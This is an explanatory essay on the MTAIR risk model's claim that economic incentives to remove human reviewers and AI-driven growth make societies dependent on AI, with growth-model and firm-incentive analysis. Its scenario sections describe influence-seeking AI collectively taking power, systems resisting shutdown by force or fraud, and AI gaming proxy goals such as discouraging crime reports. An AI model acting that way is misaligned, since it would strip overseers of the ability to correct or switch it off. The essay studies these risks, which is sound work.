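# Economic incentives to remove humans from decisions, the growth speed-up from advanced AI, and societal dependence on AI

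## The claim and the risk model it comes from

Societal dependence on AI means that a society could not switch off or replace its AI systems without unacceptable loss. In 2021, researchers mapping the debate over catastrophic risks from AI claimed, in a single sentence, that such dependence is more likely if there is a larger incentive to remove humans from economic decisions and if advanced AI speeds up world growth more. The claim matters because they consider dependence a likely precondition for two of the ways humanity could lose control of its future.

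Suppose a supermarket uses software to forecast how much bread and milk it will sell. Each evening the program proposes an order, and the manager checks it before sending it, cutting the bread, for example, when she knows the school next door is closed. She is in the loop. If the supermarket chain later lets the program send its orders straight to the supplier overnight, she first learns of an order when the truck arrives. She is then out of the loop, because the software makes the decision and carries it out without a person approving it or being able to stop it in time. The chain has an incentive to make this change if the hours saved and the fuller shelves are worth more than the losses from bad orders she would have caught. Dependence could develop later if, after some years, nobody in the shops can forecast sales and the suppliers accept only machine orders, so that switching off the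 software would leave the shelves empty.

"Out of the loop" is a standard phrase in human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines. According to the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), AI that completes a whole function, from gathering data to acting on it, puts people furthest out of the loop and makes them most likely to suffer when the system is wrong. The supermarket's overnight ordering is a small example.

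### A map of the debate

The claim comes from the Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) project, led by Daniel Eth, David Manheim and Aryeh Englander. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory funded the project's first year, and researchers from outside the laboratory volunteered. The team published its model in a series of online posts in 2021, and the claim appeared in the post on failure modes, dated December 6. A summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project*, followed in June 2022.

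In 2019 Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), diagrammed the contested hypotheses in AI alignment and the relations between them, according to CHAI's *Rohin Shah Publishes “Clarifying Some Key Hypotheses in AI Alignment”* (2019). The MTAIR project grew out of this diagram. Its team added hypotheses and rebuilt the diagram in Analytica, a program for building decision models, with each hypothesis as a node and arrows joining the nodes. The longer-term plan was to ask experts for probabilities for the nodes, then run the model many times with random draws to get a probability for each catastrophe in the model. The claim about dependence dates from the earlier, qualitative stage and included no numbers.

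An arrow from node A to node B means that information about A should change one's estimate of how likely B is, whether or not A causes B. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* (2021), the project's post on how fast AI and the economy might advance, gives an example in which the expected arrival date of advanced AI influences the estimate of how many research breakthroughs are still missing. The date does not cause the number, but someone who becomes convinced that advanced AI will arrive soon should also conclude that few breakthroughs remain.

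Write I for the incentive to remove humans, S for the growth speed-up and D for dependence. The claim then amounts to

P(D | large I) > P(D | small I) and P(D | large S) > P(D | small S).

These inequalities could hold for different reasons. Very capable AI could raise all three quantities at once, by making human approval look slow and costly, by speeding up growth, and by being hard to do without. If this common cause fully explained the inequalities, a law that weakened the incentive (say, by making firms pay heavily for unsupervised errors) might barely change dependence. It is also unclear from the wording whether each factor has an effect by itself or mainly in combination with the other.

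### The terms of the model

The team uses "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) to mean machines that, alone or together, can do, or quickly learn to do, almost all economically relevant information-processing tasks that humans do. These tasks include running a company and doing science, but the definition does not require physical work such as laying bricks. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* explains that the team avoided "artificial general intelligence" and "transformative AI" because people often read assumptions into those terms that not everyone accepts.

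The growth half of the claim concerns the world economy after HLMI. The final speed-up factor is the economy's doubling time today (about 23 years at 3% growth a year) divided by its doubling time once HLMI has matured but before physical limits constrain growth. If output doubled every 2.3 years, the factor would be ten.

An AI system is misaligned if it pursues goals that its makers or society did not want. In the MTAIR model, misaligned HLMI comes about when someone builds HLMI, nobody manages to align it beforehand, and people fail to correct it along the way. Correction could mean fixing misbehaving systems as problems appear, or using AI systems just short of HLMI to help solve the remaining safety problems first. The team expects correction to fail more often when progress is fast, because people have less time to notice and stop dangerous behavior, so speed affects the risk in their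 model even before dependence is considered.

*Distinguishing AI takeover scenarios* (Clarke and Martin, 2021) defines an AI takeover as an outcome in which AI systems with goals undesirable by human standards make the most consequential decisions about the future. This definition covers both a violent seizure of power and a handover that nobody resists.

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead so large that its holder could overcome all opposition. The holder could be a company, an army, a single AI system, or a coalition of AI systems and people.

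### From incentives to loss of control

The MTAIR team sort their catastrophes by whether anyone gains a decisive strategic advantage. In one kind, someone gains that advantage and uses it for goals badly at odds with humanity's. Humanity can also suffer what the team call loss of control, in which nobody gains a decisive advantage but HLMI systems gain influence gradually and in many places at once. Dependence on AI enters the model at this point, and the team distinguish three outcomes.

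In a slow-rolling catastrophe, HLMI systems run companies, factories and police work while pursuing measurable stand-ins for what people want. For example, a system trained to reduce reported crime may discourage reports because that is easier than preventing crimes. Together, many such systems move civilization irreversibly away from what people want. In a correlated automation failure, the systems seek money, resources and influence over people because these help them achieve their other goals, and eventually they collectively take power from humans. Both names go back to an essay by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano.

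In the destructive competition scenario, which the team label "Extreme Moloch", AI systems do what their owners ask, and the owners use them to outdo one another until most of what people value is gone. This would not be an AI takeover by Clarke and Martin's definition, because humans pursuing their own goals ruin the future.

| Outcome | Needs misaligned HLMI? | Needs dependence on AI? | What else it needs |
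| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow-rolling catastrophe | Yes | Probably | Stand-in goals so far from what people want that pursuing them threatens humanity's future |
| Correlated automation failure | Yes | Probably | HLMI that seeks influence |
| Destructive competition | No | No | Several rivals, and competition extreme enough to destroy most of what they value |

A larger incentive and a larger speed-up raise the chance of dependence, which in turn raises the chance of the two outcomes that involve misaligned AI. The second link rests on the idea that a society that can do without its AI systems can "pull the plug" when it sees them leading it astray, and can recover if they collapse. In the supermarket example, this ability depends on a manager who still remembers how to order by phone. Pulling the plug seems more relevant to a slow-rolling catastrophe, where people may have years to act.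 Recovery matters more after a correlated automation failure, which could be over before anyone can switch the systems off. The team does not pair the remedies with the outcomes in this way.

The team write only that these two outcomes "would likely depend" on societal dependence, and they are right to hedge, because dependence makes both outcomes easier to reach but does not look strictly necessary for either. A society might keep all the people, skills and equipment it needs to do the work without AI systems. But if those systems shape the figures that officials read, nobody may see a reason to shut them down until it is too late. Influence-seeking systems might also resist a shutdown by force or fraud, even if it would do little harm to the economy.

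Competition can be destructive even when the competitors don't depend on AI. Suppose that two states use obedient AI to plan and build weapons, and that each could return to human planners with tolerable losses. Neither will go first, since the other would gain an advantage, so the arms race continues and destroys what they were trying to protect.

All three outcomes assume that nobody gains a decisive strategic advantage. This is partly a matter of classification, since the model has a separate branch for cases where a single project can overcome all opposition and its goals determine what happens next. Destructive competition also depends on this assumption because a contest ends when one contestant can defeat all the rest.

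This assumption complicates what the claim implies about risk. If the slow-rolling catastrophe happens when, and only when, all four of its prerequisites hold, its probability is the product of four numbers: the chance that nobody gains a decisive advantage, the chance of misaligned HLMI given that, the chance of dependence given both, and the chance that the stand-in goals are bad enough given all the rest. With made-up values of 0.4 for dependence and 0.5 for each of the others, the product is 0.05. If faster growth raises dependence to 0.8, the product doubles to 0.10. But in the MTAIR model faster growth also makes a decisive advantage more likely. If it cuts the chance that nobody gains one from 0.5 to 0.25, the product falls back to 0.05. Misalignment may also become more likely, which would raise the product again. The claim could therefore be correct about dependence even if the effect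 of growth on this catastrophe is unclear and some of the danger shifts to scenarios in which one project gains a decisive advantage.

### Limits and status of the claim

The team admit that this part of the model is rough. They think its logic is more binary than is justified, since real outcomes differ by degree and causes do not guarantee their effects. For example, treating dependence as yes-or-no ignores that a country might manage easily without AI in advertising but not at all without it in the power grid.

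The model also leaves out the possibility of recovering from a temporary loss of control. This is somewhat at odds with the reason for including dependence, which is that a society without it could recover. A dependent society might also recover, by rebuilding its ability to function without AI over several very bad years. The model also doesn't cover a world in which some HLMI systems are aligned and others are not. In that world, a society that could not live without AI might still replace a misaligned system with an aligned one, so it would depend less on any particular system than on AI in general.

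The team assert the claim without deriving it. They write that dependence is "presumably" more likely under the two conditions, then point readers to companion work on the incentives in different takeover scenarios. They offer no mechanism or evidence at that point, and they define the incentive and dependence only by the part each plays in the diagram. The most natural reading of the diagram is that the incentive to remove humans is what a decision-maker gains, net of what it loses, by letting AI act without human approval.

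Sotala (2016) had made a related argument five years earlier in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*. He argued that as AI comes to make up more of the economy, the incentive grows both to develop more of it and to turn over control to it. The MTAIR model cannot represent this feedback loop because its arrows never lead back to where they started, and the team acknowledge that it handles feedback poorly. The incentive and the speed-up are therefore separate inputs in the 2021 claim. In Sotala's account they are linked, because growth that comes from AI increases AI's share of the economy and so strengthens the incentive to hand over more decisions. If he is right, the two conditions will tend to occur together, and it will be hard to tell from experience which of them is causing the effect.

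## The final speed-up factor and how large it could be

The growth half of the 2021 claim depends on the final speed-up factor, F, which is today's doubling time of about 23 years divided by the doubling time once HLMI has matured. With F = 280, for example, output would double in about a month. An economy that runs F times faster fits F years of today's growth into a single year, so its output grows by a factor of 1.03 to the power F each year.

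| Factor | Doubling time | Output after one year, starting from 100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 23 years | 103 |
| 2 | 12 years | 106 |
| 6 | 4 years | 119 |
| 10 | 2.3 years | 134 |
| 23 | 1 year | about 200 |
| 100 | 12 weeks | about 1,900 |
| 280 | 1 month | about 390,000 |

Very large speed-up factors could last only briefly. At F = 1,000, output would double every nine days and grow about seven-trillion-fold in a year.

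In *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, the MTAIR team base the final speed-up factor on the doubling time after HLMI has matured as a technology but before limits such as the speed of light slow growth. They suggest that this may be the fastest doubling humanity ever attains. Growth might speed up in stages, with output doubling in eight years, then in four, then in two, so a factor of three taken from the eight-year doubling would describe only the start of the change. The factor can't refer to the very last doubling either, because physical limits must eventually make doublings very slow in every scenario.

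The factor does not depend on how long the speed-up takes. An economy that reaches F = 10 five years after HLMI has the same factor as one that takes a century, but people would have far less time to adjust in the faster case.

### How the 2021 model sets the factor

The team's procedure depends on whether there will be an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI improves AI and progress keeps accelerating over a large range. They expect one through software if HLMI arrives, further gains in intelligence do not become steeply harder, no ceiling lies just above the human level, and further gains are limited mainly by intelligence rather than by, say, slow physical experiments. They also allow for an explosion through hardware, in which HLMI systems design and build computers that run more HLMI systems. AI capabilities could then grow explosively even if no single system's capabilities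 did so on a fixed amount of hardware.

If there is an intelligence explosion, the team assume the economy grows roughly hyperbolically along with AI capabilities. In hyperbolic growth, each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the previous one took. If the first doubling takes 20 years, the second 10, the third 5, and so on, output would become infinite after 40 years. Nobody expects infinite output, but Ord (2026) notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that a hyperbola can still fit part of the path well, much as an exponential curve fits the early growth of a population that later runs out of room.

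This branch of the model gives no settled growth rate from which to calculate F. The factor keeps rising until something stops it, so its value depends on physical limits that the model does not estimate. Ord also shows that growth can accelerate forever without reaching infinity at any particular date. If A is a measure of AI capability and its rate of increase is proportional to A², it reaches infinity in finite time, but if the rate is A × log A, it outpaces every exponential while staying finite at every date. He argues that which case applies in practice depends on the generation time, the time it takes to get from one AI system to its improved successor. If that time can't shrink below a few weeks, there will be no true singularity, however much each generation improves on the last.

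If there is no intelligence explosion, the team assume that growth switches to a faster exponential rate. They start from the agricultural and industrial revolutions, which on their own would suggest a doubling time of perhaps days to weeks. They adjust this estimate towards faster growth if gains in intelligence are not difficult around the level of HLMI, do not become steeply harder beyond it and face no significant upper limit. They adjust it towards slower growth if these conditions fail.

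The team planned to express the result as a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the growth rate follows a bell curve. The true value is as likely to be ten times higher than the middle estimate as ten times lower. Suppose, as a made-up example, that the middle estimate of F is 100 and there is about a two-in-three chance that F lies between 10 and 1,000. The average of this distribution is about 1,400, because a few very large values pull it up. Two people who hold the same view could therefore appear to disagree by a factor of 14 if one reports the middle value and the other reports the average.

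The step from AI to the economy is probably the weakest. The team assume that AI progress translates roughly into economic progress, and say that this part of the model needs much more detail. They note that growth might stay slower or stall even while AI accelerates, because of slow politics, regulation and "cost disease" (the tendency of work that is hard to make more productive to take up a growing share of spending).

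### Growth modes in history

The idea of estimating the next growth rate from earlier transitions goes back to the economist Robin Hanson. *A note on historical economic growth* describes his work as the main attempt at the question. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 2000) found that three modes of steady growth (hunting, farming and industry) fit estimates of world output over two million years well. Each mode multiplied world output by a few hundred and grew about a hundred times faster than the mode before it. Hanson concluded that this "weakly suggests" a new mode within the next century, with a doubling time measured in days.

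The size of the next speed-up depends on whether the shift to industry is treated as complete. In a later essay, *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, Hanson puts the doubling time of the industrial economy at about 15 years, some 60 times faster than under farming. But his fitted curve also implies that the shift is unfinished and that the economy is heading for a doubling time of about six years, 150 times faster than under farming. Another 60-fold jump from 15 years would make output double every three months, while another 150-fold jump from six years would make it double about every two weeks. Compared with today's doubling time of 23 years, these would be speed-ups of about 90-fold and 590-fold.

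Hanson's forecasts have varied by more than that. In *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), he expected a doubling time between one month and four years, which means a speed-up factor between 6 and 280. In the blog post *Testing My Growth Model*, he expected the economy to double every month or faster after a transition of less than five years. In a 2016 Fox Business interview, *What the History of Humanity's 3 Great Accelerations Suggests About the Next One*, he said that the economy doubled at least 50 times faster after each transition.

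Two transitions are weak evidence for predicting a third, and the same history also fits a different account. The essay *Hyperbolic growth* lists how many years each doubling of world output has taken since the year 0: 1,000, 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20, 15, 20, and then more than 20. This looks like one long acceleration that stopped around 1975, rather than a flat stretch followed by a step. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* similarly finds that naively extrapolating the long-run trend implies massive increases in growth this century, but that growth over the last half-century has fallen far behind that trend.

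Statistics also can't easily settle which story is right. One commenter on the essay *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, who had written a paper with such a statistical model, considered the data so bad that sophisticated mathematics may offer little more insight than verbal debate. Growth rates have risen by large multiples before, which is a reason not to dismiss a factor in the hundreds out of hand, but the historical record provides much less evidence about how likely such a factor is.

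### Four views of the takeoff

The MTAIR team use their model to summarize four positions. Eliezer Yudkowsky has long argued that AI will improve itself very suddenly. The sceptic is a composite figure. The team use "discontinuity" to mean a very large and sudden jump in capabilities around the arrival of HLMI that does not come from AI improving itself. HLMI is distributed if many systems have comparable power.

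| | Yudkowsky | Christiano | Hanson | Sceptic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intelligence explosion? | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Discontinuity without self-improvement? | Yes | No | No | No |
| Growth after HLMI | Roughly hyperbolic, with no significant doublings on the way | Roughly hyperbolic, with complete doublings of about a year on the way | Doubling in weeks to months | Doubling in years or longer |
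| Distributed HLMI? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The final speed-up factor, F, could be the same enormous number on Yudkowsky's and Christiano's views, because both have growth accelerating until physical limits stop it. They disagree sharply about whether the world economy would first go through some complete, fast doublings, during which people could see what was happening, or whether one project would outgrow everyone else before that. Hanson expects a factor in the tens or hundreds without any intelligence explosion, so very fast growth does not by itself show that AI is improving itself at an accelerating rate.

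### Weak links

Economists who doubt the larger numbers often point to the tasks that AI can't speed up. A weak link is a task that is hard to speed up and that limits total output however fast the other tasks become. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, build a growth model around this idea. In its simplest form, output is

Y = (Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + Y₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …)^(σ/(σ−1)),

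where Y₁, Y₂ and so on are the amounts of each task that the economy performs. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If σ is below 1, every task is essential and output can never exceed the amount of the scarcest one.

For a supermarket with two tasks, ordering goods and stocking shelves, and σ = 1/2, the formula becomes Y = 1/(1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂). With 100 units of each task, output is 50. If AI raises ordering tenfold, output rises to 91. A hundredfold rise gives 99, and unlimited ordering gives 100, double the original output. Output can't rise further unless shelf stocking also speeds up.

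For a whole economy, Jones and Tonetti show that making a set of tasks infinitely productive multiplies output by

(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ)),

where s is the share of spending that now goes to those tasks. Software makes up about 2% of US output. If σ is 1/2, infinitely productive software would raise GDP by only about 2%. They then suppose that AI does half of all the work for which people now receive wages, about a third of GDP, again with infinite productivity. GDP would rise by less than 20% if σ is 0.3, the value they prefer. It would rise by 50% if σ is 1/2 and would more than triple if σ is 3/4, so a great deal depends on a parameter that is hard to measure.

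These gains are one-off, and the estimates assume that the amount of other work done stays the same. If the office workers whom AI replaced became nurses and electricians, that other work would expand and the gain would be larger.

To project growth over time, Jones and Tonetti first estimate how much past growth came from automation. They used ChatGPT's research tool to list the essential tasks in several sectors of the US economy and classify which ones machines performed in each period. By this measure, machines did 33% of tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. They combine these figures with official data on capital, labor and output and find that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If firms had automated no further tasks after 1950, 87% of the productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened.

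Jones and Tonetti call the ChatGPT step a "heroic measurement", and their checks show how much their results depend on it. If automation proceeded at half the rate they obtained from ChatGPT, the lower bound on the yearly gap between machines and people in private business would fall from 3.6 points to 0.1. They also mark the paper as preliminary and warn that its numbers may change.

The forward-looking model adds research. Society spends part of its output on finding new ideas, which improve machines. Better machines take over more tasks, including research, and output rises again. The model runs this loop at two speeds. In one, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in private business. In the other, they improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, where machines have improved 9.5 points a year faster than people. For each speed, the model includes three possible outcomes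 for the last human tasks.

| Growth of income per person | 3% of tasks stay human forever | The human share shrinks towards zero but never reaches it | Machines eventually do every task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Machines improve as in private business | 2.5% in 2075, falling in the end to 0.5% | 2.5% in 2075, rising very slowly towards 19% | 2.5% in 2075, exploding much later |
| Machines improve as in the computer industry | Income stays finite | Infinite income before 2060 | Infinite income before 2060 |

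In the private-business setting, the three paths are practically the same for the next 75 years, and income per person in 2060 is only 13% above the old trend. Growth is much faster in the computer setting, at above 6% by 2030 and close to 10% by 2040. But those dates are hard to take as forecasts, because the simulation begins in 2020 with growth already at 4.2% instead of the actual 2%.

The 19% figure deserves a closer look, since it is the nearest thing in the paper to a final growth rate. It comes from the formula

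g = Φn/(1−Φ),

where n is population growth and Φ measures how strongly additional output feeds back into still more output through research and investment. With n = 1% and Φ = 0.95, g is 19%. Small errors in Φ matter enormously here. With Φ = 0.90 the same formula gives 9%, and with Φ = 0.98 it gives 49%. At Φ = 1 or above, growth explodes if the population is growing at all.

In the very long run, income per person grows by 19% a year and population by 1%, so total output grows by 20% a year, about 6 times as fast as today. But in 2075 the same economy would be growing only about 1.2 times as fast as today. How much AI speeds up growth therefore depends on whether the question is about the next fifty years or the very long run.

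Many weak links could also remain after HLMI, since by definition it need not do physical work. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that may stay human for decades include rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. HLMI could presumably design robots for some of this work, but somebody would still have to build them in large numbers, and people would have to accept them.

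### If machines can do every task

Standard growth models predict explosive growth if machines can replace people everywhere, because an economy can use its output to build more machines but can't produce more adult workers in the same way. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) explain the reasoning in *Explosive growth from AI automation*. In these models, doubling both workers and capital roughly doubles output, and more than doubles it if ideas also improve. Today, a richer society doesn't automatically have more workers. If it can spend its extra output on AI workers, those workers help produce still more output, which grows by a larger percentage each round. Erdil and Besiroglu show that explosive growth could emerge even without these increasing returns.

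They consider it a fairly strong argument that standard models predict this so consistently. But they also caution that if good institutions explain much of economic growth, adding workers may raise growth less than the models imply. Another weakness is that economists built these models to explain growth of a few percent a year, and nobody has tested them at thirty or three hundred percent.

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) start from a similar point but reach a much smaller number. They assume AI that does every economically valuable task better than people, which is more than HLMI requires. Human labor would then no longer limit output, and growth could rise towards the rate at which society accumulates computing hardware, which they put at 20–30% a year. This would be a speed-up factor of about 6 to 9. They regard infinite output as physically impossible and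 expect hardware to keep improving at its historical rate even after such AI arrives.

This estimate could be too high or too low. It could be too high because Growiec and Prettner assume that energy, cooling and the electric grid keep up with the computers, and that waiting for human decisions no longer causes delays. It could be too low because AI could find better ways to make chips or produce energy. The historical pace of hardware is also debatable. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) describes Moore's law as a doubling of the transistors on a chip about every two years. That is 41% a year and would raise the factor to nearly 12.

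*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) argues that growth could explode even before machines do everything. It models research as a network in which progress in one sector helps the others. Automation strengthens two feedback loops: better technology makes further research more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the loops together are strong enough to overcome the tendency of ideas to become harder to find. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating just 5% of research in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years.

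Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not overturn this result if automation advances fast enough. Growth also explodes in Jones and Tonetti's model once the last weak links are automated. Much of the apparent conflict between the papers is therefore about how quickly machines take over the remaining tasks, and there is little evidence on this. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, list measuring such a condition, including economic feedback loops, as future work. The six-year figure is best read as showing that modest automation outside software can matter a lot when the loops are strong.

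Users can explore this disagreement with *GATE* (2025), a simulation built by Epoch AI, a research organization that studies trends in AI. The simulation has three linked parts. In the first, spending on chips, data centers and research produces "effective compute", a combined measure of hardware and better algorithms. In the second, more effective compute lets AI perform a larger share of tasks and supply more digital workers for each task it can do. In the third, these workers and ordinary capital produce output, part of which is reinvested in AI.

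GATE's users choose, among other things, how much the economy needs human work alongside AI work, how costly it is to expand capital quickly, and how much compute AI needs to do everything people do. They can also add resources in fixed supply, such as land. GATE therefore shows what follows from an assumption about whether weak links last, but not whether that assumption is correct.

Some of GATE's simplifications probably raise its growth estimates, and others lower them. In the standard version, an imaginary planner with perfect foresight chooses all investment to maximize people's consumption over time. Real investors are less certain and do not collect all the benefits of their research, and Epoch AI offers optional settings for both problems. The model also ignores shortages of training data. In the other direction, it leaves out productivity growth from research unrelated to AI.

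### Faster AI research and faster growth

Much of the recent work on explosive progress is about AI itself, not world output. The distinction matters for the MTAIR model, in which an intelligence explosion leads directly to hyperbolic economic growth. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) examines the research side. Its co-authors include Daniel Eth, one of the leaders of the MTAIR project.

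They describe a loop in which AI systems do AI research, the research produces more efficient systems, and the same computers can then run more or better AI researchers. Whether progress accelerates depends on r, the returns to research effort. If doubling cumulative research effort more than doubles software quality, r is above 1 and each round of progress comes faster than the last. If r is below 1, progress slows.

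The estimates of r that Chan and colleagues take from three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. Using the averages of the underlying parameters, they calculate that if AI did all AI research and nothing else got in the way, each doubling of software quality would take about 76% as long as the previous one. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, nine doublings would take about 17 months. Progress would then be more than ten times as fast as today, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

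That is a tenfold speed-up in AI software, which does not imply F = 10. After nine doublings, software quality would be about 500 times higher. In Jones and Tonetti's calculation, however, even infinite productivity in cognitive work adds less than 20% to GDP if the rest of the economy stays as it is and σ is 0.3. Chan and colleagues themselves warn that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because running experiments and building supply chains for special materials take time, and companies have to comply with regulations.

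The tenfold figure is uncertain even if it is applied only to AI. The 90% range for r extends below 1 in two of the three areas, so progress might slow instead of accelerating. The estimates also come from years in which computing power grew rapidly, and that growth may account for some of the progress credited to software. Experiments may need more computing power as AI systems grow, and training a frontier system can take three months or more. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* adds that research may be hard to divide among ever more researchers working at once, so progress might not rise in proportion to the number of AI researchers.

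Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, applies weak-link reasoning to AI research itself. In his model, AI must take over a growing share of research tasks, or the remaining human tasks will hold research back. It must also get more work out of each unit of computing power, because otherwise a fixed stock of computers is spread ever more thinly over more tasks. He estimates returns of 3.45 for the growing share of tasks and 1.07 for efficiency. Both must exceed 1 for a software intelligence explosion, which occurs in 49% of his simulations. The model leaves out the computing power that experiments need, so the true odds could well be lower.

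Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* gives a similar figure, about a 50% chance that software alone would sustain accelerating AI progress. It puts the chance at about 65% for better chip technology alone and about 80% for producing more chips. Producing more chips requires factories and power plants, so that feedback loop would draw on the wider economy much more directly than a software explosion and meet more of the physical obstacles that Jones and Tonetti have in mind.

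The world economy might thus grow only modestly for years after an intelligence explosion. But an intelligence explosion could also remove weak links faster than expected, for example by producing cheap and capable robots. The MTAIR team's direct step from an intelligence explosion to faster economic growth is reasonable as a simplification, but it assumes an answer to the question that most divides the economists.

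### The factors that follow from each view

Published growth forecasts differ partly because they cover AI of different capabilities. O'Neill and colleagues report estimates that range from a few percent of additional GDP over a decade to explosive growth. They say the range is this wide mostly because AI researchers expect artificial general intelligence and economists, with a few exceptions, do not. They also note that the low estimates cover only recent models such as GPT-4. Jones and Tonetti cite two forecasts for the next decade: Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth, and Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel expect 0.7. Added to 3% growth, these figures give factors of about 1.03 and 1.2. Both forecasts are for AI roughly like today's, so they don't rule out a high factor after HLMI.

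The conversions below use today's doubling time of 23 years. Where a view gives no exact figures, the table uses two weeks to six months for "weeks to months" and three days to two weeks for "days to weeks".

| View | Doubling time | Factor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Acemoglu; Aghion and Bunel (next decade, without HLMI) | 19 to 23 years | 1.0 to 1.2 |
| Jones and Tonetti, some tasks always human | About 47 years in the end, after a faster period | About 0.5 in the end, higher before |
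| Jones and Tonetti, private-business pace, human share shrinking towards zero | About 4 years, in the very long run | About 6 |
| Growiec and Prettner | 2.6 to 3.8 years | 6 to 9 |
| MTAIR's sceptic | Two years or longer | 12 or less |
| Hanson, as MTAIR summarizes him | Two weeks to six months | About 50 to 600 |
| MTAIR's starting point from history, before adjustment | Three days to two weeks | About 600 to 3,000 |
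| Christiano | About a year at first, then ever shorter | Passes 23 and rises until limits bind |
| Yudkowsky | Ever shorter, with no significant doublings on the way | Whatever physical limits allow |
| Davidson and colleagues, if the feedback loops are strong enough | Ever shorter | Whatever physical limits allow |

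## What a firm gains and loses by removing human decision-makers

The other half of the 2021 claim concerns the incentive to remove humans from economic decisions. For a firm, the main benefits of doing so are lower costs and faster decisions, and the main drawback is losing the chance to catch mistakes. But the firm may not bear all the harm from those mistakes, so removing people can be profitable even when it makes society as a whole worse off.

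### Workers, reviewers and the power to stop

Replacing a worker, removing a reviewer and removing the power to stop a system are different steps, though discussions of automation often mix them up. A supermarket chain replaces a worker when software takes over the sales forecasts that a clerk used to prepare, but the store manager may still approve every order. The chain removes a reviewer when it lets orders go out overnight without her approval, although someone at head office might still be able to cancel a strange order before the truck leaves. Humans are fully removed from the decision only when the chain also gives up the power to stop the system, for example by signing a contract under which the supplier starts baking as soon as an order arrives.

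Having a person review every decision takes time and money, so the total cost grows with the number of decisions. Keeping the power to stop a system costs little per decision, but the firm needs someone to monitor the system and another way to get the work done after a shutdown. This power is most valuable when many errors occur in quick succession. If a faulty update makes the software repeat a $20,000 error 500 times an hour, the firm loses $10 million if it stops the software after one hour and $240 million if it takes a day.

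### When dropping review pays

A simple rule can illustrate the choice about reviewers. A firm drops human review when

R + D > p × L × s,

where R is the cost of the review, D is the cost of the delay, p is the chance that the review prevents an error, L is the loss from that error, and s is the share of the loss that the firm bears.

Suppose a health insurer uses AI to decide claims and has a person review each decision. In this made-up example, each review costs $11, of which $5 is staff time and $6 is delay. Once in 1,000 decisions, the reviewer prevents an error that would cost $20,000, such as a wrongful refusal to pay for an urgent operation, so review prevents an average of $20 in losses per decision. An insurer that bears the whole loss keeps the reviewer, but one that bears only 40% drops the reviewer because it would spend $11 to save $8.

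The insurer gains $3 per decision by removing the reviewer, but patients and others lose $12. The net loss to society is $9 per decision, or $9 million a year over a million decisions. The $12 is an externality, a cost that falls on outsiders. In this example, the insurer has a reason to keep the reviewer only if it bears more than 55% of the losses that removal causes.

Removing a reviewer can also be the right choice for everyone. If the software improves until review prevents an error only once in 2,500 decisions, review saves $8 per decision but still costs $11. Similarly, a tired employee who approves almost everything might catch half as many errors as a careful one, so the review would save $10 and cost $11.

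The insurer also has to guess how often review helps. If it tries 1,000 decisions without review, it has about a 37% chance of seeing no preventable errors, in which case it may conclude that the reviewer was useless. The savings appear in the accounts every month, while the errors are rare and may come to light years later.

### How competition spreads the choice

An insurer that drops human review and gains a net $3 per decision can cut its prices by up to that amount. Rivals whose margins are smaller than the cut would lose money if they matched it and kept their reviewers.

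Competition over speed can push even firms that bear the whole loss to drop human review. Suppose two such insurers compete, and the customers who switch to whichever answers faster are worth $10 per decision. The table shows one insurer's average cost per decision, minus the value of any customers it wins.

| | Rival keeps review | Rival drops review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Insurer keeps review | $11 | $21 |
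| Insurer drops review | $10 | $20 |

Each insurer saves $1 by dropping review, whatever its rival does, so both drop it. Neither wins customers from the other, and each ends up paying $20 instead of $11. Making them liable for their errors won't help, because they already bear the whole loss. They would need a rule that binds both.

In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) warn of this kind of race, in which competition could push companies to automate human labor, put profits ahead of safety and become dependent on AI, even though unsafe deployment is in no one's best interest. The example suggests that such a race occurs only if the customers at stake are worth more than $9 per decision and notice a slow answer more readily than a higher risk of error. Faster economic growth might strengthen the pressure by making delay more expensive.

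### The cost of checking AI's work

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build a theory of the whole economy around the cost of review. For every task, they compare the cost of having AI do it with the cost of having a human verify the result. The cost to automate a task is

c_A = H / (K × (A + P)),

where H measures the complexity of the task, K is computing power, A is public knowledge and P is the firm's private knowledge. Doubling computing power halves this cost. The cost to verify is

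c_H = w × t / S,

where w is the expert's pay, t is the time it takes for the quality of the result to become clear, and S is the expert's experience.

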